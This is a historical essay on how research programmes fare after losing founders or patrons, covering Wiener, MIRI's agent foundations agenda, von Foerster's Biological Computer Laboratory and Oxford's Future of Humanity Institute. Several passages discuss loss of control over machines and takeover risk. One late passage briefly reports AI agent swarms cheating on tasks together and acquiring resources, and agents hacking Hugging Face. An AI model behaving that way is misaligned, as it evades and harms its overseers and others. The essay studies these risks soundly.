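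Wiener had no doubt that the right technical advice for the company was to build a cheap, small, fast computer and feed it readings from photoelectric cells and thermometers. The computer would turn shafts that worked the machinery, and sensors would report the shafts' positions back to it as new data. Engineers could reprogram the same apparatus for another job. He expected this to lead to factories without employees, including the car assembly line, and guessed that a crisis would come in ten to twenty years. If a war sped up the change, there might be mass unemployment within two.

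Wiener turned the company down, but he told Reuther that silence was not enough, because the ideas were already circulating and someone else would soon urge such an obvious method on manufacturers. He offered to support the union whether it went into the business itself and kept the profits for labour or tried to suppress the ideas altogether. If the union wasn't interested, he said, he would probably have to look for a decent employer to give the ideas to, though he knew of none that was both honest enough and financially secure enough.

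In the letter, Wiener estimates that his field depended little on him. He had already written something similar in a passage of *Cybernetics* that Radical Notes' *The Dilemma of a Scientist in the Age of Cybernetics* reprints. There he said that he and his colleagues did not even have the choice of suppressing the new techniques, which belonged to the age. British work on self-correcting machines, some of it earlier than his own, suggests that he was right, though the belief was also convenient for someone publishing a book on the subject.

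Wiener's appeals to labour had little effect. The forum post *Norbert Wiener on automation and unemployment* quotes an account in which he came away frustrated, suspecting that union leaders had a limited view of what was coming. From the 1960s, more than a million American factory workers lost their jobs to the first wave of automation, including 160,000 members of Reuther's union. This fits his timetable quite well. His fear of disastrous unemployment has held up less well, since automation does not seem to have raised overall unemployment much over the long run.

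### Machines that learn

By the end of the 1950s, Wiener also worried that a machine might escape the control of well-meaning owners. *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960) begins with the popular belief that a machine can produce only what someone has put into it. People inferred from this that a machine's makers could always step in and change what it was doing.

His counterexample was a checkers program. The program scores each possible move by adding up factors such as pieces gained and freedom to move, each multiplied by a weight. From time to time it stops playing and works out from the record of earlier games which weights would have best matched the wins. It might start by valuing an extra available move at a tenth of a piece and end up valuing it at a third. After 10 to 20 hours of play and training, it could beat its programmer, who had chosen the factors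 but had not foreseen the strategy.

Wiener thought of human control as feedback too, so it could fail for lack of information as well as lack of power. He compared the danger to ataxia, in which a patient's muscles may work well but he cannot stand up because he cannot feel where his limbs are. An off switch is similarly useless to operators who learn too late that they should have pressed it. If a bottle factory is programmed for maximum production, the owner may go bankrupt from unsaleable stock before he learns he should have stopped the machines six months earlier.

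Wiener also warned in the essay about giving a machine the wrong goal. A machine that directed a push-button war would have to learn from war games, because fighting enough real wars to teach it would probably wipe out humanity first. If the rules for winning the game differed from what the country wanted, the machine might win on points in a way that destroyed the country. He also argued that people could not expect perfect obedience from a very intelligent machine. He compared them to slaveholders who wanted their slaves to be both clever and subservient, and could not fully have both. In a later interview, U.S. News & World Report's *Machines Smarter Than Men?*, he said there was definitely a danger that computers would get the upper hand, which he blamed on intellectual laziness about what machines can and cannot do.

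Bostrom's paperclip maximiser, introduced 43 years later, is much the same example as the bottle factory, with human extinction in place of bankruptcy. One of AI safety's basic ideas was therefore available in *Science*, a leading journal, in 1960, though it didn't start a field at the time. Wiener supplied a framing and a famous name, but he didn't gather a research group around the problem or find a patron for it, as the Singularity Institute eventually did.

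### How can an agent trust its successor?

From 2013 the institute, by then called MIRI, concentrated on agent foundations, the mathematical study of how an ideal agent should reason, decide and trust its successors. This agenda included the puzzles about Newcomb's problem. It also included a problem about self-improvement, which shows more clearly why the work was hard and why outsiders found it hard to judge.

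An AI could be designed to act only after proving, from a fixed set of axioms, that the action is safe. It might then consider building a successor with the same rule and axioms that finds proofs much faster. The first AI cannot check every future action in advance without doing all of its successor's thinking, so it needs a general argument: the successor will act only if it has proved the action safe, and whatever these axioms prove is true, so the successor's actions will be safe.

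The general argument fails because the first AI cannot prove that whatever the axioms prove is true. In 1955 the logician Martin Löb showed that a system strong enough for ordinary arithmetic can prove "if S is provable in this system, then S is true" only when it can already prove S. The first AI can therefore rely on its successor's proof that an action is safe only if it could have proved this itself.

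Löb's proof uses a sentence that refers to itself. Suppose that a system can prove "if S is provable, then S". Logicians can construct a sentence L which is equivalent to "if L is provable, then S". The proof then runs as follows:

1. If the system could prove L, it could also prove that L is provable. Putting these together, it could prove S.
2. The system can follow this reasoning itself, so it proves "if L is provable, then S is provable".
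3. By the starting assumption, it also proves "if S is provable, then S". It can now conclude "if L is provable, then S", which is equivalent to L.
4. The system has therefore proved L. It can verify that it has done so, and S follows.

If S is the statement that 0 = 1, a system that could prove all of its own proofs trustworthy would also prove S.

An AI can still trust a successor that uses weaker axioms. If level 0 is a basic set of axioms, each higher level adds the assumption that everything the level below proves is true. An AI at level 3 can approve a successor at level 2, and so on down to level 0, where the AI can't approve any successor this way. Starting at level 100 only postpones the problem for 97 more generations. Each AI also has to reason from weaker assumptions than its maker, which is the opposite of what a self-improving AI should do.

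In 2016 Scott Garrabrant and four colleagues avoided part of the difficulty by using probabilities instead of proofs. Their "logical inductor" prices mathematical statements as a betting market might, adjusting the prices so that no trader with a practical method of calculation can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited sum. Such a reasoner can come to trust its own future beliefs without contradicting itself. However, trusting a successor's beliefs is not the same as trusting its actions, and the reasoner would need an impossible amount of computing power.

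Critics objected that real AI systems do not decide what to do by proving theorems about themselves. The usual defence is that if nobody can explain how even an idealised agent could justify trusting its successor, nobody should feel confident about a real one. That seems reasonable, but it gives outsiders no easy way to tell whether the work is making progress or is elegant but irrelevant. Students and donors had to rely on the founders' judgement that the work mattered, so a change in that judgement was bound to affect them.

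### "Largely failed"

Agent foundations remained MIRI's main research agenda for about four years. In 2017 MIRI moved its main effort to new research directions that involved much more engineering. It had also made secrecy the default for its research, because it feared that publication would speed up the development of superintelligence. In December 2020 Soares wrote that the push begun in 2017 had "largely failed", in the sense that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main work.

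This judgment was about the engineering-heavy research, although later accounts of MIRI's defeat tend not to distinguish between the agendas. The agent foundations team stayed the same size in 2021 and 2022, but MIRI made no effort to expand it and wrote that the whole field, including MIRI, had made little progress relative to what was needed.

An employee, speaking personally in a discussion of MIRI's 2025 fundraising appeal, later called agent foundations a "slam dunk at the time" that had produced a lot of good research. The employee also described a large research push in 2020 and 2021 as the right bet, although it had led to essentially nothing. Those dates don't match the engineering programme, so the employee may have meant another project or misremembered. Outsiders cannot check the judgement either way, because they have never seen the work.

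Yudkowsky's public statements then became bleaker. In late 2021 he called the situation "incredibly grim" and saw no way out through hard work alone. On 1 April 2022 he published a post announcing "death with dignity" as MIRI's new strategy. Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, calls the post ostensibly an April Fool's joke. Yudkowsky began the post by saying it was obvious that humanity would not solve the alignment problem, "or even try very hard".

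Yudkowsky proposed to measure dignity by improvements in humanity's odds of survival, with one point for each doubling. An improvement from 1:1,000 to 2:1,000 earns the same point as one from 1:1 to 2:1, although the first raises the chance of survival by only about a tenth of a percentage point and the second by nearly 17 percentage points. This logarithmic scale gives people a reason to keep working even when they expect to lose, so the post was not quite a call to give up, though its title was more memorable than the scale.

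### The turn to policy

In January 2024 Malo Bourgon, MIRI's new chief executive, explained the strategy MIRI had adopted the year before. MIRI would press for an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI, and would explain the danger to a wide audience. It would also continue some research, probably as a lower priority.

Bourgon's two main reasons were that MIRI had lost hope that anyone would find a technical solution in time, and that its public arguments were being received better than it had expected. A *TIME* article by Yudkowsky calling for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large new training runs was the magazine's most visited page for a week. Bourgon attended a Senate forum on AI, where the majority leader began by asking everyone for their probability of doom. He still considered policy work very unlikely to save humanity, but thought every other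 plan he knew of was even less likely to succeed.

Soares and Yudkowsky were more pessimistic about research than some of their colleagues. They believed that people should not attempt technical alignment at their current level of intelligence. They wanted humanity to find ways to enhance human intelligence first, and to leave alignment to the enhanced people.

A footnote to the announcement recorded a dissent by Lisa Thiergart, whom Bourgon thanked for her thoughts on it. She agreed that a push on communications and policy could help in the short term, but thought research was MIRI's greater advantage in the medium to long term. She wanted more staff for empirical research, and technical work to support regulation, such as safety standards and ways to measure whether systems met them. She thought MIRI could also draw on agent foundations for theoretical frameworks. She expected to achieve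 more by persuading AI companies' decision-makers and building a scientific consensus than by hoping for substantial regulation within one to three years.

Her proposal would have given agent foundations a new use inside MIRI, but its leaders chose otherwise, and the team left at the end of June 2024. MIRI explained in its newsletter that Soares and Yudkowsky, who had set up and "sponsored" the team, had become increasingly doubtful as AI advanced that such work could produce significant results in time. MIRI's leaders considered changing the team's focus, or letting it run independently within MIRI's legal and financial structure with money reserved for it, but decided against both. MIRI praised the team's work warmly in the newsletter, so it was dropping an agenda it still considered good.

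A lack of money does not explain this. MIRI reported having just over two years' reserves at the end of 2024, and its spending changed less than its work did:

| Year | MIRI's spending |
|---|---|
| 2020, when the team was largest | $7.7 million |
| 2022, the lowest year from 2019 to 2024 | $5.4 million |
| 2024, as projected | $5.6 million |
| 2025, as estimated in December | About $7.1 million |
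| 2026, middle estimate in the budget | $8 million |

The 30% fall between 2020 and 2022 came after Soares's statement, and MIRI attributed its low need for funds in those years to large earlier donations and reduced research ambitions. By the end of 2025 it was spending nearly as much as at its peak, mostly on other work. In its first fundraising appeal in six years, MIRI (2025) reported a communications team of about seven full-time employees, including both men, and a separate team working on how governments could halt superintelligence. Donors did not abandon the agenda before its founders did, but nobody knows how long donors would have kept funding research that the founders no longer believed in.

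### What became of agent foundations

Garrabrant and the others left to continue as independent researchers and had to find their own support. Abram Demski, another member of the team, had to look for funding to continue his research, including his work on trust between an agent and its successors. That problem can be studied elsewhere because it needs no laboratory or private data, but the salaries and the daily company of other people working on it were harder to replace.

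The agenda no longer has one obvious home. At the end of 2025 MIRI still supported a small amount of technical alignment research. Alex Altair has built Dovetail, a small agent foundations group. Another mathematician, whom MIRI used to support, pursues a related programme based on learning theory. Individual researchers can apply to the field's smaller funders, whose grants could cover a salary for a while but could not replace an institute with millions of dollars in reserve.

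That mathematician argues that MIRI did the agenda more harm than the loss of its jobs. Because MIRI had invented and promoted agent foundations, many people took its declaration of defeat to mean that every similar approach was doomed. MIRI's extreme pessimism also gave people an excuse to ignore it. If MIRI was right, everyone was doomed anyway, so they might as well assume it was wrong.

On this account, the founders had also weakened the agenda well before they gave up on it, by paying too little attention to existing work in learning theory, complexity theory and control theory, and by tending to distrust ideas from elsewhere. The mathematician admitted having felt uncomfortable saying so while on MIRI's payroll, though MIRI had never applied any pressure. The neglect of control theory is ironic because much of Wiener's mathematics ended up in that field.

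It is hard to tell how many people MIRI's pessimism put off, because large language models gave researchers something to experiment on during the same years. Empirical alignment research would probably have drawn people away from theory whatever MIRI said. ARC kept a difficult theoretical agenda going through the same period, under leaders who still thought it worth attempting. The comparison is rough, because ARC studies the kind of neural networks that companies build, which must have made its work easier to justify to donors. Still, it suggests that theoretical research could continue after language models arrived if the people in charge wanted it to.

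### Honesty and overconfidence

Some readers of the January 2024 announcement made a simpler complaint, that MIRI's decision to give up had demoralised young people who might have solved the problem. One person replied that people should do what they think will work, and not pursue something they think won't in the hope of tricking others into trying. That person had also found the decision demoralising, but did not resent MIRI's leaders for stopping after five to ten years of serious effort.

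The reply is right about the ethics, since a founder who expected the work to fail but kept recruiting for it would be deceiving people about how to spend their careers. But a sincere forecast can still be overconfident. One critic, who had argued with MIRI since at least 2011, recalled that it used to be too sure it could build and align an AI quickly. Now it seemed too sure that alignment was unachievable. The critic put the chance of losing most of the future's value through failed alignment at about 50%, which was enough to justify a pause. The critic worried that if MIRI campaigned on a stronger claim and turned out to be wrong, everyone else who wanted a pause would also lose credibility.

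Another reader doubted that anyone had tried hard enough to know. The reader estimated that perhaps 10 to 20 people had ever come up with an original approach to the problem, and that many of them shared the same basic assumptions. Progress can look impossible until someone drops a bad assumption, and then it may come quickly. Late nineteenth-century physicists, for example, spent decades searching for the ether, and neither Lorentz nor Poincaré took the final step to special relativity, though they had many of its key ideas.

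A rough calculation shows how much weight this objection deserves. Suppose the problem has a 50% chance of being solvable with present abilities, and that if it is, each serious attempt has a 5% chance of success. After fifteen independent failures, the chance that it is solvable falls to about 32%. If the researchers thought so much alike that their fifteen attempts were equivalent to only three independent ones, the chance falls to 46%. Lowering it to 1% would take about ninety independent failures.

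The record therefore justifies some discouragement but not much certainty. But MIRI's argument was also about time. If the fiftieth attempt would succeed but superintelligence arrives after the twentieth, the researchers fail even though the problem is solvable.

### The 2025 book and its new audience

Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* on 16 September 2025. They argue that developers grow a modern AI through training instead of writing its goals, without understanding the result. They conclude that a superintelligence built with anything like present methods would acquire goals nobody intended and would almost certainly kill everyone. "Someone, at some point, just has to say what's actually happening," Yudkowsky told Albergotti (2025), in *Researchers give doomsday warning about building AI too fast*.

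The book became a *New York Times* bestseller. The economist Ben Bernanke, the geneticist George Church, Yoshua Bengio, Whoopi Goldberg and Steve Bannon endorsed it. According to MIRI, millions of people watched interviews with Yudkowsky and Soares, and several members of Congress told its staff that the book had affected their thinking. MIRI also published a draft treaty, and Bourgon testified to a committee of the Canadian House of Commons. These reports come from a fundraising appeal, though MIRI warned in it that it was too early to judge the book's effect. Even allowing for some exaggeration, Yudkowsky and Soares got a better hearing from politicians than Wiener got from the unions.

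The book also kept attention on the founders. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) complained in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* that the AI safety community had no standard argument for critics to answer, but did have "a central figure: Eliezer Yudkowsky". They treated his book as the closest thing to an authoritative statement of the case. The three had reason to be hostile, since people worried about AI had told them their work would destroy the world. But outsiders who think Yudkowsky represents the whole field may also think the field shares his pessimism.

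In a review for *Asterisk* magazine, Clara Collier objected that MIRI's central story had not changed since 2008, when Yudkowsky was imagining hand-written programs and had a low opinion of neural networks. A MIRI employee answered that the argument had never depended on how the AI was built. We can be sure that a strong chess program will beat a person even if we can't predict its moves, and the same goes for a superintelligence whose goals conflict with ours. This is a fair defence of the reasoning, but it assumes that the goals would conflict, and how developers train an AI could well affect whether they do. Collier gave the example that today's models learn from human writing, which is full of human values.

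*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026) reviewed the year since the book's publication. Representative Brad Sherman had held up the book in Congress that January. Much of the year's other news was about AI itself: programming agents that could automate hours of work, an Anthropic model that could hack as well as a national government, and the OpenAI agents that hacked Hugging Face. Yudkowsky and his colleagues described swarms of agents that cheated on tasks together, tried to acquire resources and chose leaders.

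Soares's warnings reached more people after September 2026, when a researcher named Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and posted that people building AI earnestly believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn’t added to his 401(k) in a decade* (Gioino, 2026) reports that Coxon had contacted Soares a day or two earlier, and that Soares had advised him to consider organising his colleagues instead of quitting. Soares was later very glad that Coxon had ignored him. Such events make it difficult to say how much of the new audience the book attracted.

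Success with the public has not made Soares more optimistic. In October 2026 he put the chance that humanity has less than ten years left at more than 50%, though he said this was not inevitable and he was doing everything he could to prevent it. The attack by OpenAI's agents had given him some hope, because it publicly demonstrated part of his argument and, as far as anyone knew, caused no lasting harm. When his interviewer asked what he would fund with an unlimited budget, Soares, who once helped lead MIRI's research, said he would buy the chip supply chain and stop selling chips.

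## What happened when funders and universities stopped backing a founder

MIRI gave up on agent foundations while it still had money in reserve. Heinz von Foerster, by contrast, wanted to continue his work at the University of Illinois in the early 1970s but could not find anyone to fund it.

Von Foerster's Biological Computer Laboratory (BCL) was the leading American centre for cybernetics, so it is the obvious test of Umpleby's claim that the country's few cybernetics programmes usually closed when their founders retired or died. The general claim is hard to check because Umpleby neither lists nor counts the programmes. The BCL appears to fit it well, since it closed when von Foerster, its only director, retired, but it had lost nearly all its money before he decided to go.

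### A laboratory that lived on grants

Von Foerster opened the BCL on 1 January 1958 as a division of the Department of Electrical Engineering, where he was a professor. In *A Brief History of the BCL*, the historian Albert Müller lists the 25 grants and contracts that supported it until 1974. Fifteen came from the Air Force, including eleven from its Office of Scientific Research. The Navy and the Army supplied one each. Civilian federal agencies supplied six, for projects that included a study of how the body makes white blood cells, and private foundations supplied two.

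The university covered only a fraction of the laboratory's costs. Even the secretary's wages came out of research money, as Müller points out in *The End of the Biological Computer Laboratory*, a later article built around letters between the von Foersters and their friends Gotthard and Mieke Günther. This gave von Foerster a lot of freedom. He could bring in Ashby, a psychiatrist, and Gotthard Günther, a philosopher who worked on logics with more than two truth values, without asking the electrical engineers to pay for their research.

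The Air Force never got a product it used. In the 1950s and 1960s the armed services had enormous budgets for basic research, but somebody in Washington still had to decide that a philosopher's logic deserved funding. For the BCL, the crucial people were Harold Wooster and Rowena Swanson, civilians who ran the information sciences directorate at the Air Force Office of Scientific Research. Swanson knew several members of the BCL's circle well and was planning a centre for cognitive science at the University of Georgia, in which the BCL group was to take part.

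### The decline, 1970 to 1974

The start and end dates on Müller's list show how many grants the laboratory had at any time.

| On 1 July | Grants running |
|---|---|
| 1967 | 4 |
| 1968 | 7 |
| 1969 | 4 |
| 1970 | 3 |
| 1971 | 1 |
| 1972 | 1 |
| 1973 | 0 |
| 1974 | 1 |

This is a rough guide because the grants differed in size. The fall between 1968 and 1969 only returned the laboratory to its 1967 level, so Müller's choice of 1970 as the start of the crisis seems reasonable.

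Around the beginning of that year, the Air Force pushed out Wooster and Swanson and closed their directorate. The same office funded Ernst von Glasersfeld's small research group at the University of Georgia. His contract was due to end in December 1969, but the office had promised him by telephone a renewal, a larger budget and at least one extra post. When he returned from holiday on 6 January, he learned from a telegram that the funding had stopped in December. He had three employees and did not know what to do.

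Von Foerster's position was less desperate at first. In July 1970 he wrote to Günther that he went to Washington almost every other week to look for money, but that people there kept closing off his old sources of funding. The officials he met were afraid of losing their own jobs. At the laboratory, he and his staff worked past midnight and through the weekends on proposals and reports. He was also hurrying students through their doctorates and into jobs so he would not have to support them the following year.

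On 21 August 1970 the department head, E. C. Jordan, told Günther that the Air Force would not support his latest proposal. Günther moved more of his work to Hamburg, although he said several times that he would like to come back. The Air Force renewed von Foerster's own grant that October, and it officially ran until September 1972. The money must have been nearly gone before then, because on 1 August 1972 von Foerster wrote that the BCL was down to one assistant, Kathy, and that he was paying her and all the other expenses himself. He promised Günther a copy of his newest proposal as soon as he could afford to make one.

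He had been writing proposals throughout. Müller gives the amounts, and his list of sponsors shows which ones succeeded.

| Date | Project | Sent to | Amount requested | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 1970 | Cognitive Memory | Office of Education | $139,000 | No grant |
| August 1970 | Direct Access Intelligence Systems | Air Force | $69,875 for the first year | Grant |
| June 1971 | The same, continued | Air Force | $50,000 for the first year | Grant ran to September 1972 |
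| October 1971 | Public Cognitive Computer Systems | National Science Foundation | Not given | No grant |
| February 1972 | Cognitive Technology | National Science Foundation | $917,841 over four years | No grant |
| June 1972 | Beyond Numerical Computers | Air Force | $99,906 | No grant |
| June 1973 | Cybernetics of Cybernetics | POINT, a San Francisco foundation | $16,000 | Grant |

In May 1973 von Foerster met the director of the last government agency that had not yet refused him, and learned that it would not help him either. His wife, Mai, said he did not want to spend his old age teaching introductory electrical engineering. Money from POINT paid for a final course and book on second-order cybernetics. The amount requested from POINT was about 7% of what he had hoped to get from the National Science Foundation each year.

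In June 1974 von Foerster applied to retire. When he told Jordan that summer, he said, Jordan gave an audible sigh of relief. Writers disagree about when he retired. Umpleby gives 1976, while two articles from his old department, *Von Foerster made Illinois a cybernetics "nerve center"* (Hutchinson, 2004) and *Conferences remember Biological Computer Laboratory* (Maiellaro, 2008), give 1975. Mai was already writing about his retirement in October 1974. The dates probably refer to different stages of a gradual departure, since he still had 12 graduate students in August 1974 and the laboratory did not fully close until about 1976.

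### The Mansfield Amendment

Umpleby, who had been a student at the BCL, drew Müller's attention to a political cause. Mike Mansfield, the Democratic leader in the Senate, thought the Defense Department was paying for too much research unrelated to defence. According to Physics Today, he put the amount at $400 million in a year. Defence officials replied that this was their total for relatively basic research, much of which did have military uses.

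Mansfield's restriction became law in November 1969. Section 203 of U.S. Congress' *Public Law 91-121* (1969) barred the Defense Department from funding any project without "a direct and apparent relationship to a specific military function or operation". Müller calls the effect paradoxical because opposition to the Vietnam War motivated the amendment, but the projects that lost money were the ones least related to war.

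Mansfield's amendment had a smaller immediate effect than this history suggests. He asked the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, to find out how the department had applied it. According to GAO's *Implementation of 1970 Defense Procurement Authorization Act*, the department reviewed about 6,600 basic research projects and disqualified 434. Of these, 220 had a total of $8.8 million from the 1970 budget, about 2% of that year's funds for basic research. The Air Force disqualified 151 of its 1,896 projects, including a study of whistling swans that was supposed to prevent collisions with aircraft.

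The auditors warned that 2% understated the damage, because many of the projects would have received more money in later years. The figure also leaves out new proposals that agencies rejected but would once have accepted, which may be what happened to Günther.

Nobody had defined a "direct and apparent relationship", so reviewers used their own judgement. An Air Force committee rejected 88 astronomy projects, and a senior official then reinstated 73 of them. The Pentagon's Advanced Research Projects Agency disqualified nothing. It kept a project costing nearly $9.6 million to build computer tools for behavioural scientists, although GAO thought the project belonged with the National Science Foundation. Military officials told GAO that the proper phrases could make nearly any project look relevant.

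A project therefore needed someone inside the agency who would describe its relevance in the proper terms. Von Foerster lost his two best advocates around the time the Air Force told its research offices to rewrite their statements of relevance.

Even so, his grants seem to have passed the review. The Air Force planned to close 139 of its 151 disqualified projects by the end of June 1970, but both of its grants to the BCL ran until the end of September, and it then renewed one. In October, U.S. Congress' *Public Law 91-441* (1970) loosened the test, so that a project needed only a "potential relationship" to a military function, in the opinion of the Secretary of Defense. The strict version had been law for less than eleven months. Müller writes that the amendment permanently changed the conditions for research, which may be true of officials' habits but not of the legal test.

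### The refusals closer to home

Congress also said in October 1970 that the National Science Foundation should provide a larger share of federal support for basic research. Von Foerster applied to the foundation twice, and it might have rescued the BCL if military money had been the lab's only problem.

His proposals from these years described a public information system with terminals where people lived and worked. A user would ask a question in ordinary language and get either an answer or a further question that led towards one. The system would store the question for later users. Müller sees this as a forerunner of the internet.

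The anonymous reviewers disliked the proposal. One, an expert on perception, thought that the proposed machines could not cope with even the known range of human perception. Another wanted a different programming language. A third, who seemed to know the AI research at MIT well, found the proposal incredible almost beyond description. Müller takes the reviews as a sign of how specialists treat work that crosses disciplines, and he has a point, since each reviewer judged the plan by the standards of a different field. But the sceptics were right about the difficulty, because computers could not reliably answer ordinary questions in ordinary language for decades afterwards. In old age, von Foerster told Müller that the chances of success had been "extremely good", which is hard to believe.

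These refusals give some support to the rival explanations for the decline of cybernetics. The field had no agreed standard for judging work, and at least one reviewer seems to have been a competitor. Von Foerster's interests had also shifted toward the theory of knowledge, and Müller estimates that the laboratory published fewer immediately usable results in those later years than in its early ones.

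The university had reasons not to pay for even a smaller laboratory. Students in von Foerster's autumn 1969 course on problem-solving had produced *The Whole University Catalog*, which mentioned sex and drugs. A state senator investigating campus unrest called it filthy and summoned him to a hearing. Von Foerster recalled that only tenure saved his job. Open Humanities Press' *Of Phantom Limbs and Foreign Bodies* (2013) describes the BCL as an increasing irritant to the administration, which had valued it as a "milking cow" while the contracts lasted. By then some of the BCL's protectors at the university had retired or moved to other posts, as had those in the Pentagon.

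### Lost money or no successor

Müller concludes in his later article that the laboratory's decline was due to a lack of funding "only". He was revising an older account that rested partly on von Foerster's own hazy memories. In that account, von Foerster could no longer raise money, retired on his 65th birthday, and left no successor, so the laboratory closed when he retired. Von Foerster considered this a personal failure. He was 62 when he applied to retire, so the older account is wrong at least about when he made the decision.

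The order of events supports Müller's account of the decline. The BCL went from three grants to none between the summers of 1970 and 1973, while its founder was still there and working extremely hard, so his later retirement cannot have caused those losses. Von Glasersfeld's group had the same patron but a different leader, and its money stopped around the time the Air Force removed Wooster and Swanson, about nine months before Günther's grant at the BCL ran out. If the patron was the cause, one would expect losses in both places.

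The laboratory also had people who might have carried it on. Murray Babcock had led or jointly led three of its grants. Paul Weston had built its best-known machine, an array of 400 light sensors that counted the objects placed on it. Both had started there as students and later joined the department's faculty. The Air Force proposal of June 1972 went out under Weston's name, though von Foerster co-wrote it, and it failed like the others. As late as the summer of 1975, a colleague named Kenneth Wilson visited the von Foersters with plans to continue the BCL in some form. This dismayed Mai, who thought her husband was suffering from the loss of the laboratory like an amputee with phantom pain and wanted him to accept that it was over.

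There is good reason to doubt that the BCL would have outlived its founder even if the money had lasted. The Chilean biologist Humberto Maturana, who worked there as a guest, called von Foerster "the crossing point" of all its studies and could not remember anything that one would call a BCL meeting. Von Foerster talked to each group and understood all of them, but the groups could not always understand one another. Müller found the same lopsided pattern in who cited whom. This is close to the imaginary group of ten people whose only ties run through one convenor. A generous grant could have paid everyone's salary after von Foerster left without giving them much reason to stay together.

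So "only" is about right for the decline but too strong for the closure. We also can't use the order of events to separate the effects of the amendment from those of the removal of Wooster and Swanson, because the two came within a few months of each other and nobody has shown whether one led to the other. Müller's evidence is biased too, because it consists largely of letters from one family to close friends, and a man whose proposals keep failing will naturally write more about being turned away in Washington than about weaknesses in the proposals.

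Umpleby's claim is true of the BCL, but misleading if readers take the retirement as the cause. To test it on the other programmes, a historian would need to know when each lost its last large grant as well as when its founder left.

Umpleby's own career includes a small case in which the organiser stayed after the funding ended. In the late 1970s he moderated an online discussion group for systems theorists and cyberneticians, many of them from the old BCL circle. A National Science Foundation grant paid the long-distance telephone charges. When the grant ran out after three years, the universities would not take over the bill, and it was almost fifteen years before costs fell enough for academics to use email regularly.

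### The closure of Bostrom's institute

The Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford also closed under its founder, Nick Bostrom. He had been director since 2005 and, according to EA Forum's *Future of Humanity Institute*, stayed until it closed on 16 April 2024. Ough's *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute* calls it one of the quirkiest and most ambitious academic institutes in the world.

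In its closing statement, the Future of Humanity Institute blamed "increasing administrative headwinds" in the Faculty of Philosophy, to which it belonged. Starting in 2020, the faculty did not let the institute raise funds or hire, and in late 2023 it decided not to renew the remaining staff's contracts. Anders Sandberg, a senior researcher at the institute, wrote of a "gradual suffocation by faculty bureaucracy", as quoted in the Oxford Times article *Oxford University close Elon Musk funded humanity institute*.

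According to his final report, *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, the institute studied questions that crossed many disciplines but could hardly ever hire a senior person whose subject belonged to another faculty. It also had trouble hiring anyone without a conventional academic career. Müller had described the BCL as a foreign body in its engineering department, and a philosophy faculty may well have felt the same about an institute that worked on AI and the search for extraterrestrial intelligence.

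Sandberg (2024), in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, warns that his account is neither complete nor unbiased. Oxford gave no reason for closing the institute, so the detailed explanations all come from people on the losing side. In a statement reproduced in the forum post *FHI (Future of Humanity Institute) has shut down (2005-2024)*, the university called the decision difficult, thanked the researchers and predicted that others at Oxford would continue to work in the field.

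If they are right, the institute had almost the opposite problem from the BCL. Von Foerster was free to ask anyone for money at Illinois, but almost nobody gave him any. Oxford stopped Bostrom from fundraising when he would probably have found donors, since AI safety's largest funder was by then making large grants. Even willing donors were not much help while the faculty had to approve every appointment.

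Researchers had more places to continue the Future of Humanity Institute's work than they'd had for that of the Biological Computer Laboratory (BCL). The Centre for the Governance of AI, which began as part of the institute, had become independent, and The Decoder's *Nick Bostrom sparked a global AI debate* reports that many of the institute's ideas had already entered politics and culture. By 2024, researchers worried about advanced AI could also apply to companies, nonprofits and government institutes. Von Foerster found new audiences among family therapists in California, and many former BCL students joined the American Society for Cybernetics, but the society held no meetings in the late 1970s. A visitor to the University of Illinois ten years after the laboratory closed found that nobody there remembered it.

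### Depending on a founder's patrons

Training a successor can protect a group against its founder's departure, but not against the loss of the founder's patrons, which can end a group that depends on them while the founder is still at work. In 1972 a new director of the BCL would have met the same refusals as von Foerster and had fewer contacts in Washington.

Suppose a hypothetical laboratory closes if its founder leaves or its only patron withdraws, and that each year the founder has a 5% chance of leaving and the patron a 10% chance of withdrawing. The laboratory then has a 21% chance of lasting ten years. Having a successor ready raises that chance to 35%, while guaranteeing the patron's support instead raises it to 60%. If the two risks were reversed, a successor would help more than guaranteed support, so a group needs to know which risk is greater before it decides how to protect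 itself.

While funding lasts, a laboratory's dependence on its founder is hard to tell apart from its dependence on patrons, because patrons often pay for a founder they trust. Hutchinson credits von Foerster's connections and charisma with attracting the BCL's remarkable visitors, and the same qualities presumably helped with sponsors. In that sense the laboratory's income depended on him. But it also depended on Swanson and Wooster keeping their jobs, so he could not keep the income just by staying.

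Von Foerster's long list of grants protected him less than it might appear to, since most of them came from one branch of the armed forces. Reserves like MIRI's would have helped more. Two months before his last Air Force grant expired, he was paying his only assistant out of his own pocket.

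## Evidence on research fields after a leading scientist dies

Every loss described so far had more than one possible cause. Von Foerster's laboratory lost its money before he retired, and MIRI's leaders gave up on agent foundations just as language models were drawing researchers elsewhere. Isolating the effect of losing a leader requires many losses that had nothing to do with how the work was going, and early deaths come close to meeting that condition.

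In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (2019), the economists Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin studied 452 academic life scientists who died between 1975 and 2003 while still publishing or winning grants. The title alludes to the physicist Max Planck's remark that a new scientific truth wins because its opponents eventually die. The economists drew the 452 from a list of 12,935 elite scientists, about 5% of the profession, whom they had selected for their citations, grants, patents, prizes or membership of a national academy. The median age at death was 61. On average, the 452 had each published 138 papers and received $16.6 million from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research.

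### Subfields and their matches

The economists defined each subfield around a single paper from a star's last five years on which the star was the last author, the usual position for the head of a laboratory. They used PubMed, an index of the medical literature, to find the papers closest to it in subject. PubMed's algorithm compares the words in titles and abstracts, and keywords that professional indexers assign. It does not use data on collaboration or citation, so the economists could measure those separately.

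One of the 452 scientists was Ira Herskowitz, a biologist in San Francisco who died in 2003. PubMed found 72 papers related to one of his last articles, on how yeast forms spores, and these made up one subfield. He was the last author of 12 papers in his final five years, so he had 12 subfields. The 452 had 3,076 subfields between them, and the median subfield contained 58 papers when the scientist died. A subfield that size is far smaller than cybernetics or AI safety, and closer to a single problem within agent foundations, such as how an agent can trust its successor.

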